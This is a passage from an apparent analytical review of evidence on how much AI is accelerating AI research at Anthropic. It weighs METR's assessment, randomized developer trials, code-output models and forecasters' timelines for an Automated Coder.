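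The judgment also draws on the redacted evidence. The benchmark analysis alone already gives 1.9x, so readers can't tell whether that evidence raised METR's estimate or only made METR more confident in it.

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The news agency AP (2026) omitted this limit from its summary, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks because their designers need answers they can mark. Developers can also train models more easily on such tasks because they can automatically reward a correct answer.

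An AI might write ten filters for the team that filters training text, test each one and correctly report which works best. The team still has to decide whether to spend another month on filtering or work on something else, and nobody can check that decision the same afternoon. A model's skill at testing filters could improve twice as fast as before while its judgment about research improves at the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's finding significant but has the same reservation about more complex real-world work.

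The limit matters less for the feedback loop than it might seem, because AI research contains many well-specified tasks, and an AI that gets better only at those can still take over much of the coding and testing. But if choosing what to test then becomes the slowest part of research, further progress on benchmarks would speed up research less and less.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

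A progress multiplier measures only the speedup that AI causes. Anthropic's progress could also have doubled relative to the past because the company bought more chips, hired more people or had a run of good ideas. METR therefore had to judge the cause separately, and it called its figure of 80 percent a guess with substantial uncertainty.

METR was confident in rejecting compute growth as an alternative explanation, because Anthropic's training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this view. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

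The interviews give some idea of how AI might have had this effect. One researcher told METR that before AI, needing a day or two of coding per idea put people off some experiments, and that they now try far more of them. Another said code was no longer a limit on the work, which left only ideas and compute. Employees mostly described AI helping people do research, but they also mentioned early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training.

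Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay counted two who credited hiring, one as the top cause and the other as one of the top two. A third favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. These people know the company's research firsthand, so their disagreement is a good reason to treat the 80 percent as a rough figure.

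METR also had access to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji. In October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. As in the earlier staff surveys, employees were estimating the effect on their own work, while METR wanted to know how fast the company's models were improving.

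### Who gets credit for the extra compute

The most detailed criticism of the 80 percent figure came from Karthik Tadepalli in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli accepts for the sake of argument that AI started the acceleration but points out that METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Anthropic could also have increased its experiment compute, and it had a strong incentive to do so, because if AI lets researchers write up ten ideas in the time one used to take, chips to test the other nine become much more valuable.

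Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for experiment compute. Suppose AI makes labor four times as productive. If the price per chip stays the same however many the company uses, the company gets the most for its money by also increasing experiment compute fourfold. The labor increase then multiplies research speed by 2.14 and the compute increase multiplies it by 1.87, for a combined 4x. By the exponents, 55 percent of the gain comes from labor and 45 percent from compute. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent, which attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute, and leaves 20 percent unexplained.

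The calculation depends heavily on the cost of compute. Anthropic can get more compute for experiments only by buying chips or by taking them away from training and customers, and both probably become more expensive as it uses more. The more that cost rises, the less compute the company adds and the larger AI's share of the credit. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If labor and compute are poor substitutes for each other, as the employees' comments suggest, AI's share would stay below 75 percent even if the cost rose fourfold with every doubling.

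Tadepalli considers two other ways to defend METR's figure. Anthropic might have been slow to move its chips to research, but the 80 percent figure would require it to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli doubts this because allocating compute is among an AI company's most important decisions. Alternatively, labor might matter about nine times as much as compute. But AI companies seem to spend less on staff than on experiment compute, which suggests that labor's exponent is, if anything, below 0.55. If it were 0.3, as researchers' share of the cost of training models suggests, AI's part of the acceleration would be only 24 percent by the same method.

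Tadepalli inferred the increase in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's records. METR saw internal compute data, so it may have known that Anthropic added less. METR wrote that it expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli thinks is true because Anthropic can keep adding more. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

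METR may also have counted the extra compute as an effect of AI, which is the most charitable reading Tadepalli suggests. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to move those chips to research, so in that sense AI caused the whole gain. The progress multiplier is narrower. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold chips at the level that earlier growth would have provided, so the multiplier excludes any extra experiment compute that a company adds because of AI. If Anthropic did add compute for that reason, Tadepalli's share is closer to what forecasters need, even if METR's fairly describes what caused the acceleration.

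The next table shows how much this matters. Each share applies to the increase over the old pace, so 80 percent of an increase from 1x to 2x gives 1.8x. The table then converts overall progress into research speed using Greenblatt's assumption that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress.

| METR's overall figure | Research speedup if AI's share is 44% | Research speedup if AI's share is 80% |
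|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 2.2x |
| 3x | 2.3x | 3.4x |

METR's central estimates thus imply that AI makes algorithmic progress about 2.2 times as fast, but figures from 1.2x to 3.4x are compatible with its report and Tadepalli's objection. The true multipliers could be slightly higher, because AI already gave researchers some help during the earlier period METR used for comparison.

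### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra works backward from the doubling to the labor speedup behind it. Algorithms are only one part of AI progress, so Cotra estimates that they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the labor speedup has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about 4x to 9x. Greenblatt's 5.3x falls within this range.

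Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10x because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each later one takes more work. Before AI sped up research, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the rising difficulty. At twice the pace, the difficulty grows faster but the number of human researchers grows as it did before, so AI has to help more every month to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra describes 10x as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

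Cotra is surprised that the result is close to the 12x from the Slack polls. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because employees who answered the poll may have counted extra things they would never have made without AI. Cotra also assumes that AI is responsible for roughly a doubling, which Tadepalli disputes.

METR's estimate bears on the disagreement between Anthropic and Greenblatt about how much labor contributes to progress. If the 12x in October was a true labor speedup, Anthropic's April figures imply a labor exponent of 0.25, which gives overall progress of 1.6x, while Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives 2.9x. METR's central estimates attribute 1.8x to AI, which lies between the two. So either employees overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, or labor matters less than Greenblatt assumed, or ideas have become noticeably harder to find.

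Few people outside Anthropic had expected such a large speedup so soon. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had reported an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's earlier doubts make its conclusion somewhat more credible, because its researchers were not trying to confirm a view they already held.

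### The threshold of 2

Whether the speedup is above or below 2x has practical consequences for Anthropic. According to Cotra's summary, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

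In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, as Brinsa reports. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2x. METR derived a speedup of 1.97x from one leading indicator in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

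METR's objection is reasonable. Nobody can measure the speedup precisely enough to distinguish 1.97x from 2x, and METR's own estimate could be off by far more than that difference. Anthropic considered it possible that there was no margin, but a reader of the public report might have assumed a comfortable one.

In a companion report to its assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because a warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for overlooking partial speedups, but by August the main question was how large the speedup had become.

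Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it. The first condition is harder to meet than METR's 2x figure suggests, because Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest rate the company had sustained, while METR compared with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was unusually slow for part of that time, twice the rate for the whole period would be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

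The second condition depends on the dispute over experiment compute. If AI directly produced 44 percent of the acceleration and additional chips produced 36 percent, Anthropic could argue that automation was not the main cause, even if it had added the chips only because its AI models gave researchers many more ideas to test.

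## Reported speedups checked against measurements

Most estimates of the AI speedup depend on people judging how fast they would work without AI. In early 2025, METR tested that judgment in a randomized trial of 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools such as Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model.

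The developers took 19 percent longer on the tasks for which they could use AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this result with their own estimates. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 percent. They therefore believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

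The economists METR asked predicted a time saving of 39 percent, and the machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. These outside experts were further off than the developers, so wanting to look productive can't fully explain the developers' mistake.

After the trial, METR shelved a project to track the acceleration of AI research through interviews with researchers, and it became more pessimistic about simple staff surveys. Most developers in the trial got the direction of the effect wrong, even though they were judging work they had just finished. A researcher who estimates a company's progress multiplier has to judge far more than their own recent work.

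### Why there is no standard correction

People sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up, so dividing every reported speedup by 1.5 wouldn't be a reliable correction. That adjustment would turn the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview into 2.7x. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* also describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, in which freelance developers completed a standard programming task 56 percent faster with AI but estimated their gain at only about 35 percent. That task was small and self-contained, while METR's developers worked in large projects where they knew many details that the AI didn't.

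Critics of METR's trial also argued that its participants were new to Cursor and would have become faster with practice. *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a commentary that collects reactions to the trial, presents this as a serious objection but gives evidence against it. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, yet 14 of the 16 rated themselves average or better at it by the end, and the developers didn't seem to improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. One developer was 38 percent faster with AI. Inexperience could more easily explain the slowdown than the developers' failure to notice it.

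A second trial with the same AI might not have reproduced the slowdown. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyzes the data on the assumption that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat could plausibly have found that developers using AI took anywhere from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. The original trial is therefore weak evidence about how much AI helped developers in general, and no evidence about the AI of late 2026. It is better evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them even when they use it every day.

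*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted coding, finds the same pattern in a larger collection of claims. The highest gains come from companies and self-ratings, the lowest from independent measurement, and the extremes are about 70 percentage points apart. The review also compares METR's trial with Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff. Part of the gap between their results may reflect a real difference in speedup, because Anthropic's employees also had different tools, different projects and colleagues who had reorganized their work around AI. The review therefore goes too far when it attributes the gap to the method of measurement alone on the grounds that both studies involved AI models of similar quality.

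### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data had become an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

The table gives METR's (2026) raw results and converts them into speedups, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

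| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Returning developers, second trial | –18% (–38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| New developers, second trial | –4% (–15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both new estimates are compatible with no speedup. But the people and tasks that AI helps most were probably missing from the data. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

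Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of a speedup. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take ten hours each by hand and 9.5 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, METR measures a speedup of 1.05x. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 120 hours to 80, a speedup of 1.5x.

Some participants also abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly gave up on the slowest tasks, the tasks they finished would make work without AI look faster than it is. Others ran AI agents in the background while doing something else and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

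METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds for these developers, though it thought the selection affected only a minority of people and tasks. That seems right, but refusing to work without AI shows that people like it or expect it to help. The developers in the first trial also expected it to help, and one of them hesitated to join the second trial partly because "I really like using AI!" A strong preference for AI is therefore weaker evidence of a large speedup than it would be if people judged their own speed well.

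Trials can also overstate the speedup. *Cyborg evals* points out that engineers who have come to depend on AI are slower without it than engineers were before AI existed. In the essay's example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 takes 20 hours by hand today. If it takes four hours with AI, a trial today would measure a 5x speedup, although the engineer is only twice as fast as in 2024. The comparison with 2024 is better for estimating the progress multiplier, because people in a company without AI would have kept their skills.

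The second trial therefore doesn't rule out the larger gains people report. Its estimates are lower than the median value gains in METR's survey of 349 technical workers, but both could be accurate because the trial is missing so many of the most promising tasks.

### Two models on one research task

Researchers can avoid these refusals by giving everyone AI and comparing an older model with a newer one. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), participants had to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. This is ordinary work at an AI company. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time.

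People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours, a 1.8x speedup from the newer model. The result comes from a single task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

The design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and because everyone pursues the same goal, extra work of little value can't inflate the result. METR also measured the time directly, so the result doesn't depend on how fast people felt they were working.

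In the pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, but the progress multiplier compares working with AI to working without it. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task as working by hand, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, the full speedup from Fable 5 was 1.8x.

The pilot shows that a change of model can nearly double people's speed on at least one kind of research work. This makes the jump in Anthropic's staff surveys, from a median of 2x for Opus 4.6 to about 4x for Mythos Preview, more believable. However, the pilot tested Fable 5 rather than Mythos Preview, and it measured a single task rather than a whole job.

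The 1.8x figure is probably too high for a researcher's whole job. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay that recommends this kind of comparison, warns that researchers will tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, which are also the tasks AI companies train their models to do well. A script's running time is very easy to grade. If work like this takes up half of a researcher's week and the other half goes no faster, switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 makes the researcher about 1.3 times as fast overall.

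METR also counted only the hours people spent actively working. An agent that runs unattended for a long time can save its user effort without producing the result much sooner, and the speed of research depends on both effort and elapsed time.

The essay proposes a set of about 50 tasks, which researchers would replace every few months as engineers' work changes. It estimates that testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000. A series of these tests could compare each model with the next, but only the early comparisons could relate the results to work done without AI.

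### What eight times as much code implies

Another way to estimate the speedup is to measure what employees produce. In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's researchers.

Kwa treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

**research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 – β)**

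Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. The formula has the same form as the one Greenblatt uses to combine labor and compute. Kwa sets β to 0.5, roughly the middle of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, a serial labor acceleration of 2.83x.

More code may be of little use without more of everything else, so Kwa repeats the calculation with a CES function, in which a shortage of one input can limit the benefit of more of another. Its parameter σ measures how easily code can replace other work. At σ = 1 the function is the same as the formula above, and at lower values code and other work depend more on each other.

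| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher's overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The last column hardly changes because the amount of code is already known. If extra code is of little use, sensible researchers spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding at least 20 times as productive, which leaves them a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they spend almost all their time coding, and AI only has to make each hour four or five times as productive to produce the same amount of code.

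The close agreement is partly luck. For a code increase of M, a small change in σ away from 1 changes the logarithm of the overall speedup by about

**β(1 – β) × [(ln M)²/2 – ln M] × (change in σ)**

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, so M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to this.

Kwa also considers that AI may speed up work on unimportant code much more than work on important code. For example, if coding time was divided equally between the two before AI, AI might make the unimportant half 22.6 times as fast and the important half 2.8 times as fast. The overall speedup is then 2.49x. It ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x across the divisions Kwa finds plausible.

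### How a count of code can mislead

All of these results depend on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa keeps it at 0.5 but acknowledges substantial uncertainty. With eight times as much code, the speedup is 1.87x if β is 30 percent, 2x if it is a third, and 4.3x if it is 70 percent. Changing β therefore affects the speedup much more than changing σ.

The line count may also overstate the increase in output, because AI often uses more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers had some tasks where they could use AI and some where they couldn't, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would put Anthropic's real increase at 4.4x instead of 8x, and Kwa's model of important and unimportant code would then give a speedup of 1.84x to 2.08x.

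Kwa doubts that wordy code explains more than about half of the increase. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. Kwa has the impression that the newer models are not much wordier. Even if the first 2.5x came entirely from wordier code, the remaining 3.2x increase would be enough for a 1.8x speedup. But researchers who produce this much code may no longer have time to read it, so they could fail to notice it getting wordier.

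Some of the code is concise but barely useful, because it comes from Cadillac tasks that nobody would have done by hand. In Kwa's models, each additional piece of code is worth less than the one before, so the models account for this as long as people use their time well. But people may write code because it is fun or convenient, or because their company encourages it. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI makes coding faster, and expects the wordiness of the code to stay more constant. The count also includes everyone at Anthropic who merges code, and product code may not help research.

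The effects of these problems multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is worthless, Anthropic's researchers produce only 2.7 times as much useful code, and their speedup falls to 1.6x. Neither assumption is extreme, so Kwa's conclusion that the speedup is probably above 2x is less certain than it appears from the narrow range in the table.

Kwa's simplifying assumption that AI helps only with code makes the basic estimate of 2.83x too low. AI also summarizes papers, analyzes results and catches mistakes in plans. If it made this other work even 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise to 3.22x. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone, taking everything into account, is about 2.5x. Greenblatt's formula converts this to a research speedup of about 1.65x.

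### Code counts and staff surveys

Kwa's basic formula also works for the earlier quarters. The next table compares its results with the surveys Anthropic published at about the same time. The results are not corrected for wordy or useless code.

| Quarter | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Speedup implied by the code | Speedup reported by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.5x (132 employees); median 2x (18, mostly heavy users) |
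| Early 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | Median 2x, mean 2.5x (Opus 4.6) |
| Spring 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | Geometric mean about 4x (Mythos Preview) |

The surveys used different groups and averages, so only large differences between their results mean much. Until early 2026, the staff's answers were close to the speedups implied by the code. But if half of the new code was padding, the implied speedups would be 1.1x, 1.7x and 2x, and the staff would have overestimated their gains in every period.

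*Vibe Coding* lists another measurement from the 2025 study of 132 employees but rates it as weak evidence. Engineers merged 67 percent more pull requests per day than before. If coding took half of their time, this implies a speedup of 1.3x over the year. The staff's own estimates rose from 1.2x to 1.5x in that time, a factor of 1.25.

The reported 4x speedup for Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with the measured code output. Even if every new line of code was as good as an old one, a 4x speedup would require AI to have made all other research work twice as fast. That is unlikely given most descriptions of the models' strengths, including Anthropic's remark that the acceleration was mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. The 4x is therefore probably too high as an estimate of serial labor acceleration, though it may be a fair estimate of how much longer the same work would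 have taken without AI.

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x for the same spring looks low by this measure. It corresponds to 2.4 times as much useful code, so the average new line would have to be worth less than a third as much as an old one. That is possible if wordy code and unnecessary projects are both common. Anthropic could check this by removing code from old and new samples wherever that doesn't change what the programs do, and by asking its researchers which of the sampled projects they would have spent their own time on before AI.

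## How forecasters set the multiplier and use it in their models

Surveys, trials and code counts disagree, so forecasters weigh them and choose a multiplier. That choice can move a forecast by years. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the models behind *AI 2027* and predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than those models had. A significant part of the difference came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding.

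The table lists estimates forecasters have made since then. Each covers a different quantity, so the last column converts them all into a speedup of overall AI progress, using Greenblatt's constants (a labor exponent of 0.55, with two-thirds of progress coming from algorithms). Kokotajlo's figure covers only coding, so converting it also requires assuming that coding was half of research work before AI and that AI doesn't help with the other half.

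| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Estimate | Speedup of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Serial labor acceleration at Anthropic | 1.55x | 1.18x |
| Greenblatt, by August 2026 | Uplift to AI research labor | 1.7x | 1.23x |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Coding uplift | 2x | 1.14x |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Overall AI progress | 1.7x | 1.7x |

On a common scale, the first three estimates are close together. The gain in overall progress in the November estimate is three to five times as large as in the other three.

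Greenblatt's April figure, from the Redwood Research post on Mythos Preview, was a guess based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of AI models. He thought the serial labor acceleration had been about 1.3x with Claude Opus 4.5. He later gave the AI Futures Project a private estimate of 1.7x.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain how Kokotajlo arrived at 2x for coding. He took 1.04x, from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound because the developers who gained most from AI had tended not to take part. He also considered the 4x that Anthropic's staff had reported and Greenblatt's 1.7x, which covered research labor as a whole and would presumably have been higher for coding alone. He did not use a formula to combine these figures, and a forecaster who trusted the trial more or the staff less could reasonably have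 chosen 1.5x.

Panels of forecasters have mostly estimated future acceleration, not how much AI speeds up research today. In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a future 3x acceleration in the growth of effective compute. The institute's LEAP panel of AI experts also forecasts what AI will do in the coming years. A panel's probability of future acceleration can't serve as a model's starting value, because it doesn't show how much AI helps now, but it can be checked against later events. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled would not yet count as the 3x acceleration in the 2025 question.

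### From coding uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift to predict when the first Automated Coder will arrive. Until August 2026 it relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. This method requires guessing the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut that guess from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Time horizons were also growing faster than the group had expected. These two changes and some new data moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

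Lifland and colleagues think the level of coding uplift an Automated Coder needs is much less uncertain, probably because of how the milestone is defined. At an uplift of 20x, a company that stopped using AI for coding would keep only a twentieth of its coding output. It would rather lose its engineers than stop using AI if the AI could produce more than that twentieth with help from the remaining staff, so the AI doesn't have to match what it and the engineers produce together.

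Their simple model assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

**months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed – 1) ÷ (uplift today – 1)]**

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift is 2x today, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20x. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

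The next table shows how many months it takes to reach 20x from other starting points.

| Coding uplift today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 19 |

With a five-month doubling time, starting at 1.2x puts the Automated Coder in spring 2029, and starting at 4x puts it in autumn 2027. The disagreement about today's uplift therefore shifts the date by about 20 months. The date is most sensitive to the starting value near 1x, because halving the gain above 1x always adds one doubling time. Lowering the start from 1.2x to 1.1x delays the date by five months, while lowering it from 4x to 3.9x delays it by about a week. With Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04x as the start, the Automated Coder is 44 months away.

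The uplift an Automated Coder needs has less effect on Kokotajlo's estimate. The group's full model puts this uplift at 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo chose 20x because the full model doesn't account for the fact that companies can use AI on coding tasks less efficiently than they use people. Using 32x would add less than four months to his estimate.

The full model treats coding as a collection of tasks of varying difficulty. The forecasters use today's uplift to help estimate how much of this work AI can already do. They also specify how fast the uplift is growing, and the model calculates how capable an AI would have to be to do all the tasks. It then simulates how long AI companies would take to build such an AI. In the model, the uplift grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as AI gets closer to doing all the tasks.

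The starting value also affects the model's estimate of how much effective compute past progress required. An earlier version assumed that AI was not yet speeding up AI research. Suppose effective compute would grow tenfold in a year without AI help but actually grows twelvefold. The earlier version would match that year's improvement in time horizons to tenfold growth, so its estimate of the effective compute needed for further improvement would be too low and it would predict an Automated Coder too early. The group corrected this in August because it no longer considered AI's contribution negligible.

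Each forecaster gave a different weight to coding uplift, time horizons and a third method based on AI companies' revenue, then adjusted the result using their own judgment. All three forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
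| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's answer. Lifland chose a later date because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model assumes. He had made a similar adjustment for *AI 2027*, where the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

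### Does a steady bias leave the trend intact?

The five-month doubling time started from Anthropic's staff surveys. Lifland and colleagues interpret them as showing that coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's capability scores, so the group dated the model to when the trend would have reached its score. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

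Kokotajlo accepted that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this doesn't affect the growth rate unless the bias has increased significantly. Whether he is right depends on the kind of mistake they make. The table starts from the reported rise, without the adjustment for Mythos, and shows what the true uplift would be for several kinds of mistake.

| What employees get wrong | True uplift at the start | True uplift seven months later | Doubling time of the true gain |
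|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25x | 4x | 2 months |
| They report three times the true gain | 1.08x | 2x | 2 months |
| They report 1.2 times the true multiplier | 1.04x | 3.3x | 1.2 months |
| They report 1.5 times the true multiplier | 0.83x | 2.7x | None, because AI slowed them down at the start |
| They report 1.25 times the true gain at first, but three times later | 1.2x | 2x | 3 months |

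Kokotajlo's argument works if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, as in the second row, because the true gain then starts lower but grows at the same rate. If they instead exaggerate the whole multiplier by a constant factor, the true gain started much closer to zero and grew faster than the surveys suggest. If the exaggeration is large enough, there was no gain at the start and the formula stops working.

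METR's first trial suggests that people overstate the whole multiplier, not just the gain, because its developers reported a speedup when AI had slowed them down. Overstating the whole multiplier by a factor of 1.5 can turn a slowdown into a reported speedup, which exaggerating only the gain can't do. So a steady bias doesn't guarantee the right growth rate, though this one would mean that Kokotajlo's estimate of growth was too low.

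A growing bias, as in the last row, would make his estimate too fast. METR's example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests shows how the bias could grow even if people always answer in the same way. If AI doubles the speed of the pull requests, the value of the day's work rises by 41 percent, but someone who considers how long the new tasks would have taken without AI reports a 50 percent gain. If AI makes pull requests five times as fast, the value rises by 124 percent and the same person reports 200 percent. The reported gain goes from about a fifth too high to about three-fifths too high because better AI encourages people to do more extra work.

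The estimated doubling time also depends on which survey comes first. Anthropic's larger 2025 study found a productivity gain of 50 percent. If the rise began at 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the gain doubled every 2.7 months instead of every two. Small differences between early answers change the doubling time this much because the early gains are small.

Two other sources support a doubling time in Kokotajlo's range. Kwa's basic formula implies that AI raised the output of Anthropic's researchers by 60% in late 2025 and by 180% in spring 2026. That gain tripled in about half a year, so it doubled a little faster than every four months. Greenblatt's guesses rose from 1.3x with Opus 4.5 to 1.55x with Mythos less than five months later, which implies that the gain doubles about every five months. Both sets of estimates cover all research labor, not just coding, and neither is very reliable. But Kwa's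 estimate comes from code counts instead of self-reports, so a bias in the staff surveys can't explain it.

### Can uplift predict when AI replaces engineers?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post objected that even a very large speedup doesn't show that AI can replace the people it speeds up. An AI could make a programmer 20 times as fast and still contribute nothing without that programmer. The commenter wanted evidence of AI working independently and thought such evidence should count for much more than speedups.

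Suppose AI can do 95 percent of coding work instantly and engineers have to do the remaining 5 percent, which makes them 20 times as fast as before. If the company can't operate without that 5 percent, it still needs its engineers. If researchers or managers can do it instead, even slowly, the company may prefer to keep the AI over the engineers. The coding uplift is the same in both cases, but the company has an Automated Coder only in the second.

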